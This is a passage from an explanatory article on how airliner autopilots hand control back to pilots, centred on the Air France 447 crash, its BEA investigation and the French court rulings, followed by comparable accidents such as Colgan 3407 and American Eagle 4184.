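# Startle, Surprise and Abrupt Handback of Control from Flight Automation

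## What does it mean for automation to hand back control?

A handback is the passing of control from an automatic system to a human, whether or not the human requested it. On an airliner, it happens when the autopilot disconnects and stops moving the flight controls. Nearly every flight includes a routine handback, because pilots usually switch the autopilot off themselves before landing. The troublesome handbacks are the unrequested ones, which happen when the automation meets conditions it cannot handle. The best-known case is Air France 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, a little over four minutes after its autopilot disconnected.

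### Autopilot, autothrust and flight director

An autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces. The elevator on the tail pitches the nose up or down, and the ailerons on the wings roll the aircraft. Fuller systems also move the rudder, which swings the nose sideways. *Flight Controls*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's handbook for pilots, describes a range of autopilots. The simplest move only the ailerons. More advanced ones hold a height, a heading or a rate of climb, or follow a route from the navigation equipment.

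Autothrust adjusts engine power to hold a speed or a thrust setting. The flight director draws two bars on the pilot's main display, one for pitch and one for roll, but does not move any controls itself. When the bars form a centred cross, the aircraft is on the path the guidance computer has calculated. A pilot can follow the bars by hand or let the autopilot carry out the same commands.

On the A330, a single type of computer runs the autopilot, the autothrust and the flight director, and the aircraft carries two of these computers. According to *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the account of Air France 447 by the French accident investigation authority, BEA, each computer needs at least two air-data units and two inertial units that it considers valid. The aircraft has three of each. The air-data units calculate speed and height from air pressure, and the inertial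 units supply attitude and speed over the ground. A problem that spoils two air-data units can therefore take away the autopilot, the autothrust and the flight director together.

Airspeed measurement is the weak point. A Pitot probe, a small tube facing into the airflow, measures the pressure of the oncoming air, and the air-data unit compares this with the still-air pressure from sensors elsewhere on the fuselage. At high altitude, a dense cloud of ice crystals can overwhelm the probe's heater and partly block the tube, generally for a minute or two. The BEA gives the example of an A330 cruising at 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8 (eight tenths of the speed of sound). If ice lowers the Mach reading to 0.3, the indicated airspeed falls from 272 knots to 97 and the indicated height drops by about 300 feet, even though the aircraft has neither slowed nor descended.

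### Trim, stall and the flight envelope

An aircraft will fly hands-off only in a narrow combination of speed, power and attitude. Outside it, the pilot has to keep pushing or pulling on the controls unless the trim system removes that force. On a small aircraft, trim is usually a tab on the trailing edge of the elevator. Most jet airliners tilt the whole horizontal tail surface with a motor-driven screw. If a pilot or an autopilot keeps holding the controls without the trim catching up, the aircraft is out of trim and will pitch or roll as soon as the controls are released.

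A stall happens when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle, the airflow separates from the upper surface, and lift falls sharply. It has nothing to do with the engines. The angle between the wing and the oncoming air is called the angle of attack, and its critical value, according to the FAA, is roughly 16 to 20 degrees, depending on the design. Because a stall depends on this angle, it can occur at any speed and with the nose pointing in any direction. Pilots recover by reducing the angle, normally by lowering the nose.

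High, fast flight leaves a smaller margin than those figures suggest. The A330's stall warning sounds at a lower angle of attack as Mach number rises. According to the BEA, the normal angle of attack in cruise at Mach 0.8 is only about 1.5 degrees below the warning threshold, a margin of some 40 knots of airspeed. The A330's displays did not show angle of attack directly.

The flight envelope is the range of speeds, heights and attitudes within which an aircraft can fly safely. The aircraft stalls if it flies too slowly or at too high an angle of attack, and the loads may damage its structure if it flies too fast.

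### Protections that can disappear

In older aircraft, the pilot's controls pull cables or work hydraulic valves. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, they send electrical signals to computers, which calculate how far each surface should move. The rules for turning the pilot's input into surface movement are called control laws. This lets the manufacturer build the envelope into the computers. Under Airbus's normal law, the aircraft will not stall even if the pilot holds the sidestick fully back. *Flight Control Laws*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, lists the A330's other limits as 30 degrees nose-up, 15 degrees nose-down and 67 degrees of bank.

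Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023) credits these protections with an 89% fall in loss-of-control accidents for the latest generation of airliners equipped with them. Those aircraft are also newer in every other respect, so the protections cannot account for the whole reduction.

They depend on good data, however, and when the data go bad the computers fall back to simpler laws.

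| Law on the A330 | Pitch: what the sidestick commands | Roll: what the sidestick commands | Defence against a stall | Automatic trim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor (the "g" the aircraft pulls) | Rate of roll | Computers limit the angle of attack | Yes |
| Alternate 1 | Load factor | Rate of roll | Warning only | Yes |
| Alternate 2 | Load factor | Position of the roll surfaces | Warning only | Yes |
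| Direct | Position of the elevator | Position of the roll surfaces | Warning only | No |

The flight control computers vote on airspeed, normally by taking the middle of three values. If one value strays too far from the other two, they reject it and average the remaining pair. If that pair then disagrees too much, they reject both and drop to alternate 2 law. If the voted speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second, the effect is the same. Airbus says normal law survives any single system failure but may not survive certain combinations of failures. Ice in one cloud can block several probes at once, so a single cause can produce multiple failures.

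Boeing designed the 777 differently. The control column gets heavier as the pilot nears the edge of the flight envelope, but a pilot who keeps pulling can go past it. The 777 can lose its protections too, and when it does, it also loses the autopilot.

### How an autopilot comes to stop

Automation usually hands back control when a pilot disconnects it. Each pilot has a disconnect button on the control wheel or sidestick, within reach of a thumb or finger. Crews use it in trouble as well as in routine flying. Aviation Week's *Bird Strike Damage Led To Air France A350 Airspeed Incident, BEA Says* describes a crew who saw their airspeed displays disagree and switched to a backup source. They then disconnected the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director, although all three were still available, and flew by hand until landing.

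In most designs, a pilot can also disconnect the autopilot by pushing or pulling firmly on the controls, without pressing a button. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), its guidance to manufacturers, mentions 25 pounds of force on the column or wheel as a suitable threshold on some types, high enough that a pilot who bumps the column while climbing into the seat does not trigger it. A steady push below the threshold is more dangerous because the autopilot stays on and the automatic trim may run opposite to the pilot's input, so the aircraft lurches when the autopilot finally disconnects.

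Faults and disagreements between sensors can also make the automation hand back control. If one of the A330's two guidance computers loses valid data, the autopilot running on it disconnects, and the other computer takes over the autothrust. If both lose valid data, the flight director bars vanish and the autopilot disconnects with a red message and a "cavalry charge" alarm. The autothrust disconnects too, and the engines stay at whatever thrust they had until a pilot moves the levers or presses the disconnect button on them. When the data recover, the flight director bars reappear by themselves after about a second, unless someone has switched them off, but a pilot must press a button to get the autopilot back.

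An autopilot may also reach the limit of its authority, the largest control movement it is able or allowed to make. The FAA's example is ice building up unevenly on the wings. The autopilot applies more and more aileron to hold the wings level, and the flight looks normal to the pilots. If the autopilot then disconnects, the aircraft rolls. The FAA reports that such situations have progressed to loss of control. It would prefer the autopilot to stay engaged, with an alert early enough for the crew to take over by choice. On Airbus aircraft, the autopilot disconnects at the edge of the flight envelope when the high-speed or high angle-of-attack protection becomes active.

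Engineers specified all of these triggers in advance, as thresholds and comparisons. A learned system has no such list, because its behaviour comes from training on data and not from hand-written rules. NASA has researched flight controls of this kind, using a neural network that adapts to a damaged aircraft. The worry is that a learned system may not detect when it is in an edge case, a situation rare in or absent from the data or conditions for which it was built.

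### Why disconnect when the data are doubtful?

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so somebody or something has to keep flying it, and switching off the autopilot needs a justification. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) contrasts this with industrial plants, where the straightforward response to a failure is often to shut the process down.

Automation hands back control partly because of what it would do with a false reading. If the indicated speed collapses while the true speed is unchanged, an autothrust set to hold speed will add power that the aircraft does not need. A falsely high reading is worse, since the system will slow the aircraft towards a real stall. Voting among the sensors helps only while most of them are right. Suppose two probes ice over slowly and at the same rate, so that two units show 200 knots and the third, correctly, shows 270. The vote then rejects the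 correct reading because it differs from the other two. FlightGlobal quoted Airbus on cases in the A330 and A340 fleet in which contaminated air-data equipment "was not able to isolate the faulty information".

Automation that silently compensates for a failure can also hide it until it is too large to correct, as with the uneven ice. Bainbridge concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". A disconnect with a loud alarm makes the failure obvious and leaves the decision to a pilot, who can compare pitch, power and height to work out which instrument is wrong.

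All this assumes that the pilot is ready to take over. FAA guidance treats it as necessary for a pilot to assume manual control "immediately" after a disconnect, and the rule behind it assumes that corrective action begins "within a reasonable period of time". The pilot must notice the alarm, have hands on the controls at once, and still be able to fly manually at that height and speed, all while diagnosing the fault. Bainbridge's central argument is that designers who automate whatever they can leave people with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. She added that manual skills decay without use, and that a takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than average just when they may have less.

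Automation can also be designed to stay connected when airspeed data are doubtful. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2023) describes a backup speed that the aircraft calculates from angle of attack, weight and load factor, without the Pitot probes. This backup has been available on all Airbus aircraft since 2021. In another Airbus design, the autopilot, flight director and autothrust remain available even if the backup also fails, provided the flaps and slats are retracted, but they only keep the aircraft level and on its heading. Designers chose disconnection based on what they judged the computers of the time could safely do, and better sources of data change that judgement.

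### What the pilot receives

A handback transfers the controls, the physical state of the aircraft, and the understanding of that state. Control of the surfaces passes instantly, but the controls may not behave as they did a moment earlier, because the data fault that disconnected the autopilot can also have changed the control law. When an A330 drops from normal law to alternate 2, the sidestick now moves the roll surfaces directly, and the flight computers no longer prevent the pilot's pitch inputs from stalling the aircraft.

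When automation hands back control, the pilot inherits the aircraft's physical state, good or bad, including its speed, height, attitude, thrust and trim. After a disconnect in smooth, level, well-trimmed cruise, the aircraft will fly on much as before for at least a little while. If the autopilot was holding a large aileron input to counter the effect of ice, the same alarm sounds, but the aircraft is about to roll and the pilot's first task is to stop the roll.

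Getting control back does not give a pilot an immediate understanding of the situation. The A330's red AUTO FLT AP OFF message identifies the lost function but not the cause, which the pilot has to work out from other messages and the instruments. Bainbridge observed that people who control a process by hand keep a running picture of it in their heads, built from their own predictions and decisions, and that operators in some plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to form one. An airline pilot starts from a better position, having usually been sitting in front of the instruments all along, but may have only a few seconds.

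The alarm itself can startle the pilot and make it harder to respond. Startle is a fast, involuntary reaction to a sudden, intense stimulus, with tensed muscles and a racing heart. Surprise is the mental and emotional response to a mismatch between what a person expects and what they perceive. The FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook* notes that startle may or may not lead to surprise. A pilot can jump at the cavalry charge alarm and know at once what has happened, or stay calm and keep flying based on an outdated understanding of the situation.

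## What happened on Air France 447 after the autopilot disconnected?

Air France 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. Its autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 UTC the next morning, and the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28. The BEA reconstructed those four minutes and 23 seconds from the two flight recorders, which a salvage team raised from the ocean floor in 2011. Ice caused false readings on the cockpit's airspeed displays only during about the first minute, but the aircraft was stalling by the time all three displays matched again.

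### The first 46 seconds

The captain had gone to rest eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, had 2,936 hours of experience. The pilot monitoring, in the left-hand seat, had 6,547 hours, and had flown this type of aircraft for more than five times as many hours as his colleague. The captain had nonetheless implied that the less experienced man would stand in for him. It was dark, and the aircraft was in cloud at 35,000 feet, crossing the belt of storms near the equator. The pilot flying had been uneasy about this for some time. He wanted to climb above the cloud, but the outside air was too warm for the aircraft to go much higher.

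At about 2:10:04, ice crystals began to block the Pitot probes. The airspeed reading from the right-hand air-data unit fell sharply, and then the reading from the left-hand unit did too, for less than a second. That was long enough for the autopilot to disconnect, the cavalry charge alarm to sound, and the flight controls to change from normal law to alternate 2. About three seconds later, the standby unit's airspeed reading also fell, the autothrust disconnected, and the flight director bars disappeared.

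A gust hit the aircraft at the same moment, and the aircraft rolled from wings level to 8.4 degrees of right bank in two seconds, with neither pilot touching his sidestick. The pilot flying announced "I have the controls" and moved his stick to the left and back. He had some reason to pull back, because the nose had just dipped by two degrees and his display showed a loss of about 330 feet, a false reading caused by the ice. But he pulled much too hard for that altitude. The load on the aircraft reached 1.6 g, and within ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees up.

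After the control law changed, the stick moved the roll surfaces directly, so the pilot flying had to correct the bank by hand. He swung the stick almost from stop to stop, which kept the aircraft rocking. The computers were still holding the flight path in pitch, so he needed to make almost no pitch inputs. When the BEA simulated this part of the flight without his inputs, the aircraft went on rolling gradually, but its pitch and height hardly changed.

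The stall warning sounded twice in these first seconds, for less than a second each time. It should have lasted longer, but ice in all three probes made the Mach readings so low that its angle-of-attack threshold jumped to about 10 degrees, which cut the warning off. The monitoring pilot asked, "What is that?"

At 2:10:16 he said "we've lost the speeds" and began to read failure messages aloud. By then the aircraft was climbing steeply, at up to 7,000 feet per minute. An airliner at that height can climb that fast only by losing speed, and by 2:10:36, when the left-hand speed display recovered, the aircraft had lost about 50 knots.

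The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to go down. The pilot flying pushed forward enough to lower the nose to about six degrees, but not enough to stop climbing. For a moment the roll was under control and the angle of attack was a little under 5 degrees. The monitoring pilot then returned to diagnosing the fault. He switched the right-hand display to the standby air-data unit, apparently to give his colleague a valid speed, just as the right-hand unit was about to recover. The standby reading was still wrong, so the switch left the pilot flying with a false speed for longer.

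At 2:10:51, 46 seconds after the disconnect, the stall warning started again. This time it ran for 54 seconds.

### From the stall to the sea

The pilot flying set maximum thrust and pulled back on the sidestick. Automatic trim still works in alternate law, and over the next minute it moved the tailplane from 3 degrees to 13 degrees nose-up, where it stayed until the end of the flight. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet with its nose 16 degrees up, then began to fall. At 2:11:37 the monitoring pilot took control, and the pilot flying took it back almost immediately without saying anything.

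The captain returned to the cockpit five seconds later. The aircraft was at about 35,000 feet, as it had been when he left, but it was descending at 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. Almost immediately, the stall warning stopped. The angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to work, so the computers treat their data as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, and the warning cannot sound without valid data.

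This logic exists to prevent false alarms, but here it made the stall warning return when the pilot flying pushed the nose down, because the data became valid again, and stop when he pulled back. The warning restarted ten times after the captain's return, and at least two of those times the pilot flying appears to have responded by pulling. The captain had to work out what was happening from a few instruments and from two colleagues who told him that they had lost control and had "tried everything". The BEA concluded that none of the three identified the stall. The aircraft hit the water with its nose still 16 degrees up, descending at nearly 11,000 feet per minute.

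### What the cockpit showed the crew

The autopilot disconnect was far more noticeable than the fault behind it, because the disconnect came with a loud alarm and a red message, while the fault appeared as a changing number on a speed scale. The BEA concluded that the crew detected a problem because the autopilot had disconnected, and at that moment did not know why it had.

Failure messages appear on seven lines of a central display called ECAM. Instructors teach crews to read it once the aircraft is under control, because it should help them work out what has failed. On this flight, no message identified unreliable airspeed. The flight control computers had a monitor designed to detect ice in several Pitot probes at once. It worked, but the crew saw only the consequences, which were the loss of autopilot and autothrust and the change to alternate law. The computers also re-sorted the messages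 by priority, so their order changed quickly. To the crew, this may have looked like several separate failures, and a worse and more complicated problem than a loss of airspeed.

One line of the cockpit's fault messages gave a maximum speed of 330 knots or Mach 0.82, but none gave a minimum. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may have believed the aircraft was going too fast. The airflow was noisy, the shaking that comes with a stall can be mistaken for an effect of high speed, and an arrow on his speed scale indicated acceleration, at least around the time the stall warning began. Nearly a minute into the warning, he said "I have the impression we have speed", cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. Raising the nose is a sensible way to slow an aircraft down, but it makes a stall worse.

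The altitude alarm, which warns pilots that they have left their selected altitude, also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning, and nobody cancelled it. At 2:10:47 one of the pilots pressed an illuminated caution button, perhaps to stop the noise, but the button that silences the altitude alarm was the unlit one beside it.

The flight director bars disappeared when the air data was lost and reappeared when it returned. Each time they reappeared, they could be following a new vertical target, which was shown only in small text at the top of the display.

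| Bars visible | Vertical target | What the aircraft was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2:10:08 | Hold cruising height | Cruising, then starting to pitch up |
| 2:10:17 to 2:10:21 | Capture cruising height | Climbing |
| 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 | Climb at 6,000 feet per minute | Climbing steeply |
| 2:10:42 to 2:10:43 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute | Still climbing |
| 2:10:47 to 2:11:40 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute | Stalling, reaching its greatest height, then falling |
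| 2:12:52 to 2:12:58 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute | Falling in a deep stall |

The flight director bars did not always command nose-up when their target was a climb. At 2:10:26 the nose was so high that the bars at first directed the pilot to lower it, and he did. But just before the long stall warning they showed a slight nose-up command, and during the stall they may have led him towards a pitch of about 12.5 degrees. The stall-warning procedure for take-off uses the same pitch, and the BEA suggests that he may have remembered the number and kept to it. The recorded pitch stayed close to the bars, on average slightly above them. This is consistent with him following them but doesn't prove it, because the recorders do not show where a pilot is looking.

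### How much does startle explain?

The BEA used the term "startle effect" more narrowly than many retellings of the accident suggest, writing that the excessive nature of the first inputs "can be explained by the startle effect and the emotional shock" of the disconnect. In the BEA's view, crews' lack of practical training in flying by hand at high altitude and the unfamiliar control laws made the reaction worse. It regarded surprise three seconds after the disconnect as normal for any crew.

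But the pilot flying kept pulling, and here the BEA wrote that "the same is not true for the persistence of this input". It ruled out, with reasonable certainty, that his seating position had made him pull by accident. It offered several possible explanations and did not choose between them:

- The roll, the speed or the ECAM messages held the crew's attention.
- Surprise and stress led him to carry out, more or less consciously, the climb he had been hoping to make before the disconnect.
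- The aircraft was at the edge of the cloud layer, and clear sky attracted him.
- Trying to understand the situation used up the mental resources he needed for flying.
- Turbulence altered his sense of how the aircraft was responding to his inputs.

After the long stall warning began, the pilot flying may also have kept making nose-up inputs because he believed the plane was going too fast, because he was following the flight director bars, or because he shared a common belief among pilots that an Airbus cannot stall. That belief is true only in normal law. The monitoring pilot had read out the change to alternate law, but the pilot flying may not have understood what it implied.

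All of this is inferred from stick movements and voices. The BEA did not strictly separate startle from surprise either, and attributed the large first roll input to "the effect of surprise". The distinction between the first pull and the rest is better supported than any single item on the list, because a brief reflex cannot explain most of a four-minute flight path.

The design also gave the other pilot little chance to catch the error. One pilot cannot easily see what the other is doing with a sidestick, and at night in cloud the monitoring pilot could judge the aircraft's attitude only from the instruments. On older aircraft, a pilot has to pull harder and harder as the aircraft slows towards a stall, but the pilot flying had no such cue. In alternate law, the A330 will hold its path as it slows and can stall with nobody touching the stick.

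### How other crews coped with the same failure

To find out whether this crew was unusual, the BEA studied thirteen earlier cases in which A330s and A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The cases came from five airlines, with four from Air France. In all thirteen, the autopilot disconnected without the crew's intervention, the aircraft stayed within its flight envelope, and the crew later got the autopilot back.

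The pilots in the other incidents mostly held the cruise attitude or descended. Apart from five deliberate descents after stall warnings, the largest of 3,500 feet, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. Some of these crews were without reliable airspeed readings for much longer than the crew of Air France 447. The longest continuous loss was three minutes and 20 seconds, compared with 29 seconds on Air France 447's left-hand display.

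However, the BEA found no sign that any of these crews had carried out the opening steps of the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which pilots are supposed to recall from memory: turn off the autopilot, autothrust and flight directors, then set a known pitch and thrust. The stall warning sounded in nine of the thirteen cases, and in a wider set of seventeen crew accounts, many pilots said they had thought it inconsistent with the situation. In seven of the thirteen cases, the crew re-engaged an autopilot during the event, twice while two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong.

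The pilots on an earlier flight also reacted violently at first, but that flight did not end fatally. On 12 November 2003, at least two probes iced up on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM at 36,000 feet. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them all the way. Over four minutes, their inputs took the aircraft between 1.96 g and minus 0.26 g, and the angle of attack reached 10 degrees. But they pushed forward hard when the stall warning sounded, and the aircraft's altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The BEA cited this flight as another illustration of startle.

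The thirteen cases cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because the BEA left out several known events for lack of data. They do suggest that ignoring a short stall warning and forgetting the procedure were common, and that Air France 447 was unusual in that the pilot kept pulling back on the stick during a long warning.

Both co-pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but it did not come to mind. The BEA pointed to a difference in symptoms, since the real event produced many failure messages and the simulator exercise had produced none. Air France had also made the memory steps conditional on the flight being "dangerously affected". Its crews practised the manoeuvre at low altitude and tended to associate that phrase with hitting high ground.

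### What the BEA wanted to change

The BEA issued 41 safety recommendations on subjects including training, simulators and cockpit ergonomics. FlightGlobal's safety editor, David Learmount (2012), noted that better pilot training came first among the recommendations for EASA, the European regulator.

The BEA criticised airlines' simulator sessions for their lack of surprise. Trainees more or less knew which failures to expect, and in the stall exercise they waited for the warning with the right response already prepared. They never learned how shock affected their own handling or their ability to work with the other pilot. They also practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, where the margin before the warning is much wider than in cruise.

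On ergonomics, the BEA questioned whether flight director bars should ever reappear without a pilot's action. It argued that a visual signal should accompany the spoken stall warning, since pilots under heavy load tend to favour what they see over what they hear. It also saw merit in a stall warning that keeps working at very low measured speeds, and in a display of angle of attack and the aircraft's energy. These changes would have affected the information the pilots had after the autopilot disconnected, but would not have kept it engaged. Later systems that can keep flying without valid airspeed avoid the handback.

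### Rival readings of the accident

Explanations of the crash differ mainly in how far back they place the cause. The narrowest places it in the cockpit. Learmount called the initial upset "self-generated", and the BEA's simulation supports him on the facts, since it showed that the aircraft would have stayed near its cruising height without pitch inputs. Airbus and Air France relied on pilot error in their defence. The best evidence for this explanation is that thirteen other crews met the same fault in the same family of aircraft and did not lose control. But those crews shared several of this crew's failings and were lucky that the failings mattered less, which is evidence against part of the explanation.

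Learmount observed that when an authority certifies an aircraft, it assumes that pilots have certain basic skills. The Air France 447 pilots were fully qualified and had trained to international standards. If they lacked those skills, he argued, the standards were at fault and other crews were at risk too.

A third explanation starts with the aircraft's design. The computers in effect had a diagnosis that never reached the crew, the flight director bars returned with a new target, and the stall warning stopped as the stall deepened. Most of the crews on the thirteen earlier flights coped with the same messages and bars, so the design cannot be a sufficient cause. But none of those flights went far enough outside the flight envelope to encounter the design's worst feature, the silencing of the stall warning.

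The remaining reading concerns decisions made before the flight. The BEA reported that the manufacturer, the airline and the authorities had exchanged a great deal of information about the known problem of ice in Pitot probes, and had begun replacing certain probes. They considered the remaining risk acceptable as long as aircraft did not stray far from their flight paths, because crews had a procedure to follow. They had not noticed that crews were not following it. I think this is the BEA's most telling finding on responsibility because it links the other readings. The safety case for the design depended on a crew response that the incident record did not support.

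### The French courts

French criminal courts have disagreed about whether Airbus and Air France were responsible for the crash. Investigating judges dismissed the case against the companies in August 2019, appeal judges sent it to trial in May 2021, and the trial court acquitted both in April 2023. The trial court found some errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, Claims Journal reported in *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped, according to Arab News in *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026), but they then appealed the acquittal.

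On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittal. It convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros, according to its published summary (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). Arab News quoted the court as holding them "solely and entirely responsible".

Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists the faults on which the court based its decision, four by Airbus and two by Air France. Airbus had not provided an ECAM message explaining the origin of the failure in its first seconds, although earlier incidents had involved all three probes. It introduced its new stall recovery procedure only after the accident. It had kept the airspeed failure in the "major" category, when the more serious "dangerous" category would have allowed the authorities to ground the aircraft. It had also been slow to inform the airlines. Air France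 had trained its pilots inadequately and had failed to act on what its crews reported in 2008 and 2009. The court held that each fault had certainly, though indirectly, contributed to the deaths, and it rejected the argument that the pilots' errors alone had caused the crash.

The court's finding on ECAM closely matches the BEA's criticism of the display, although the BEA investigates to improve safety, not to assign blame. The court's finding on stall recovery is harder to reconcile with the BEA's account. The court reasoned that the procedure would have let the crew react correctly, and it cited experts who thought the aircraft could still be recovered at 35,000 feet. But a pilot has to recognise a stall before applying the procedure for it, and the BEA doubted that this crew ever did. The BEA also thought it was doubtless too late to regain control by the time the captain returned.

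The French airline pilots' union, SNPL, welcomed the conviction in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, which reviews questions of law. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus pointed out that the ruling contradicted both the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. No decision by the court had been reported by early December 2026.

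## In which other accidents did the autopilot give up at a bad moment?

Air France 447 was level, in trim and at a safe speed when its autopilot disconnected. Other crews have taken over aircraft in a far worse state because the autopilot had been correcting for ice, lost thrust or falling speed while the flight looked normal. On two later flights, AirAsia 8501 and West Air Sweden 294, a fault suddenly removed automation or protections, as on Air France 447.

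| Flight | What the automation was compensating for | What the crew could see | What triggered the disconnect | State of the aircraft | Time until control was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Airlines 006, Boeing 747SP, 1985 | Lost thrust on one outer engine | Falling speed, control wheel turned well to the left | The captain | Slow, rolling right, autopilot at its roll limit | Seconds (the crew later recovered) |
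| American Eagle 4184, ATR 72, 1994 | Ice ahead of the ailerons | Some ice, but no large loss of speed | Ailerons moving too fast | 184 knots, starting to roll right | Under a second |
| Comair 3272, Embraer EMB-120, 1997 | Thin, rough ice on the wings | Low speed, little or no visible ice | Automatic, as the bank steepened | Slow, flaps up, in a left turn | Seconds |
| Colgan Air 3407, Bombardier Q400, 2009 | Too little engine power to hold speed | Falling speed | Stall warning | Slow and trimmed nose-up, but not stalled | Seconds |
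| Air Algérie 5017, MD-83, 2014 | Thrust held too low by iced engine sensors | Speed falling for over five minutes | Came about 20 seconds into the stall | Stalled at cruising height | Already lost |
| AirAsia 8501, Airbus A320, 2014 | Nothing significant | Repeated rudder-limiter messages | Loss of power to two flight computers | Level, then rolling left | About a minute |
| West Air Sweden 294, Bombardier CRJ200, 2016 | Nothing | Attitude displays that disagreed | Conflicting pitch commands | Level and in trim | About 20 seconds |

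The autopilot disconnected on its own on only four of these flights. The captain of China Airlines 006 switched it off, and the crew of AirAsia 8501 apparently cut the power to the computers it needed. On Air Algérie 5017, the autopilot stayed on too long.

### How an autopilot hides a problem

Just as an autopilot can mask uneven ice by adding aileron, it can mask falling speed by gradually raising the nose to hold altitude. A pilot flying by hand would feel the growing effort needed on the controls. According to the FAA's *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, a policy statement proposed in 1999, the agency had long certified autopilots assuming that a pilot would notice unsafe behaviour, partly from the aircraft's movement and sound, but accidents convinced it that those cues were not enough.

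On China Airlines 006, an early example, the 747's right outer engine lost thrust at 41,000 feet over the Pacific, which pulled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot could counter this with the ailerons and spoilers, but not with the rudder, the normal control for uneven thrust. As the speed fell, the autopilot reached its roll limit and the aircraft began to roll. The captain, occupied with the engine and the speed, disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The 747 rolled over and dived, and the crew regained control below 10,000 feet. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 747SP-09 N4522V, Tuesday 19 February 1985* gives peak loads of 4.8 g and 5.1 g during the dive. The official probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and failure to monitor his instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

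The crew of Comair 3272 may not have known that anything was wrong. The autopilot disconnected during a left turn at 4,000 feet near Detroit, and the aircraft rolled almost upside down (Flight Safety Foundation, 1999). All 29 people on board died. In its *Comair Findings*, the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, lists the disconnection as a factor in the excessive roll, along with disturbed airflow and uneven engine power. The pilots had not switched on the boots, the inflatable strips that break ice off the front of the wings, probably because they did not perceive significant ice.

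Four years later, another EMB-120 slowed in icing at 17,000 feet over Florida while its autopilot kept trimming the nose up. The autopilot suddenly disconnected, and by the time the pilots regained control at 10,000 feet, the tail was damaged. AIN's *Icing and Autopilot related Incidents* adds that Comair's EMB-120 pilots often kept a leg against the trim wheel to feel when the autopilot moved it.

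The crash of Colgan Air 3407 near Buffalo, which killed 50 people, had little to do with ice. The crew had reduced power and were configuring the aircraft to land, and the autopilot raised the nose to hold height as the speed fell. When the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of an approaching stall, activated, the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flying, but the captain pulled back and stalled it. The autopilot had helped to conceal the loss of speed, but the speed was on the displays throughout, and there was still room to recover when the autopilot disconnected.

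The crew of Air Algérie 5017 had even more time. French investigators concluded that ice had blocked pressure sensors at the front of the engines, probably because the crew had not switched on the engine anti-icing. The false pressure readings made thrust appear higher than it was, so the autothrottle kept engine power too low. Over about five and a half minutes, the speed fell from 290 to 200 knots while the autopilot raised the nose to stay at 31,000 feet. The aircraft stalled, and about 20 seconds later the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft rolled sharply left. All 116 people on board died.

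On 28 September 2026 the Paris criminal court convicted Swiftair, the Spanish airline that operated the flight for Air Algérie, of involuntary manslaughter. allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026) reports that the court imposed the maximum fine of 225,000 euros and found that negligent crew training had certainly contributed to the accident. A Spanish court had dismissed the same case. A representative of the victims' families accused Swiftair of trying to shift the blame to the pilots, the autopilot and Boeing. The Paris court's reasoning resembles the appeal court's finding on training in the Air France case, since neither court accepted that a crew's poor reaction was enough to decide the case.

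An earlier disconnect might have helped here. The FAA required one on the Mitsubishi MU-2, a small turboprop, to stop its autopilot from trimming the nose up until the aircraft stalled. AIN's *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing* (2009) asks why the FAA thought this important for the MU-2 but not for the ATR 72 or the EMB-120.

### Ice behind the boots at Roselawn

American Eagle 4184 left Indianapolis for Chicago on 31 October 1994 with 68 people on board. Controllers told the crew to circle at 10,000 feet near Roselawn, Indiana, and kept extending the hold. The ATR 72 had been holding for 39 minutes before the upset, and the autopilot had been on since just after take-off.

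According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996), the air was about minus 3 degrees Celsius and contained drizzle that was still liquid. Some drops were as large as 2 millimetres across, far larger than the aircraft was certified for. Large drops run back along the wing before they freeze, so they built a ridge on top of it, behind the de-icing boots and in front of the ailerons, where the pilots could not see it.

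The location mattered because the ATR's ailerons have no hydraulic power. Cables and rods connect them to the control wheel, and the passing air normally pushes them back towards neutral. If the airflow separates from the wing just ahead of an aileron, this force can reverse and push the aileron towards its stop, which engineers call a hinge moment reversal.

About 24 minutes before the upset, the captain remarked that the nose was high in the turns, and the crew extended the flaps to 15 degrees, which lowered it. The manuals did not prohibit this in icing. Most of the ice ridge then formed while the flaps were extended. One pilot mentioned ice nine minutes before the upset, and the first officer said "we still got ice" about two minutes before it, but neither sounded worried.

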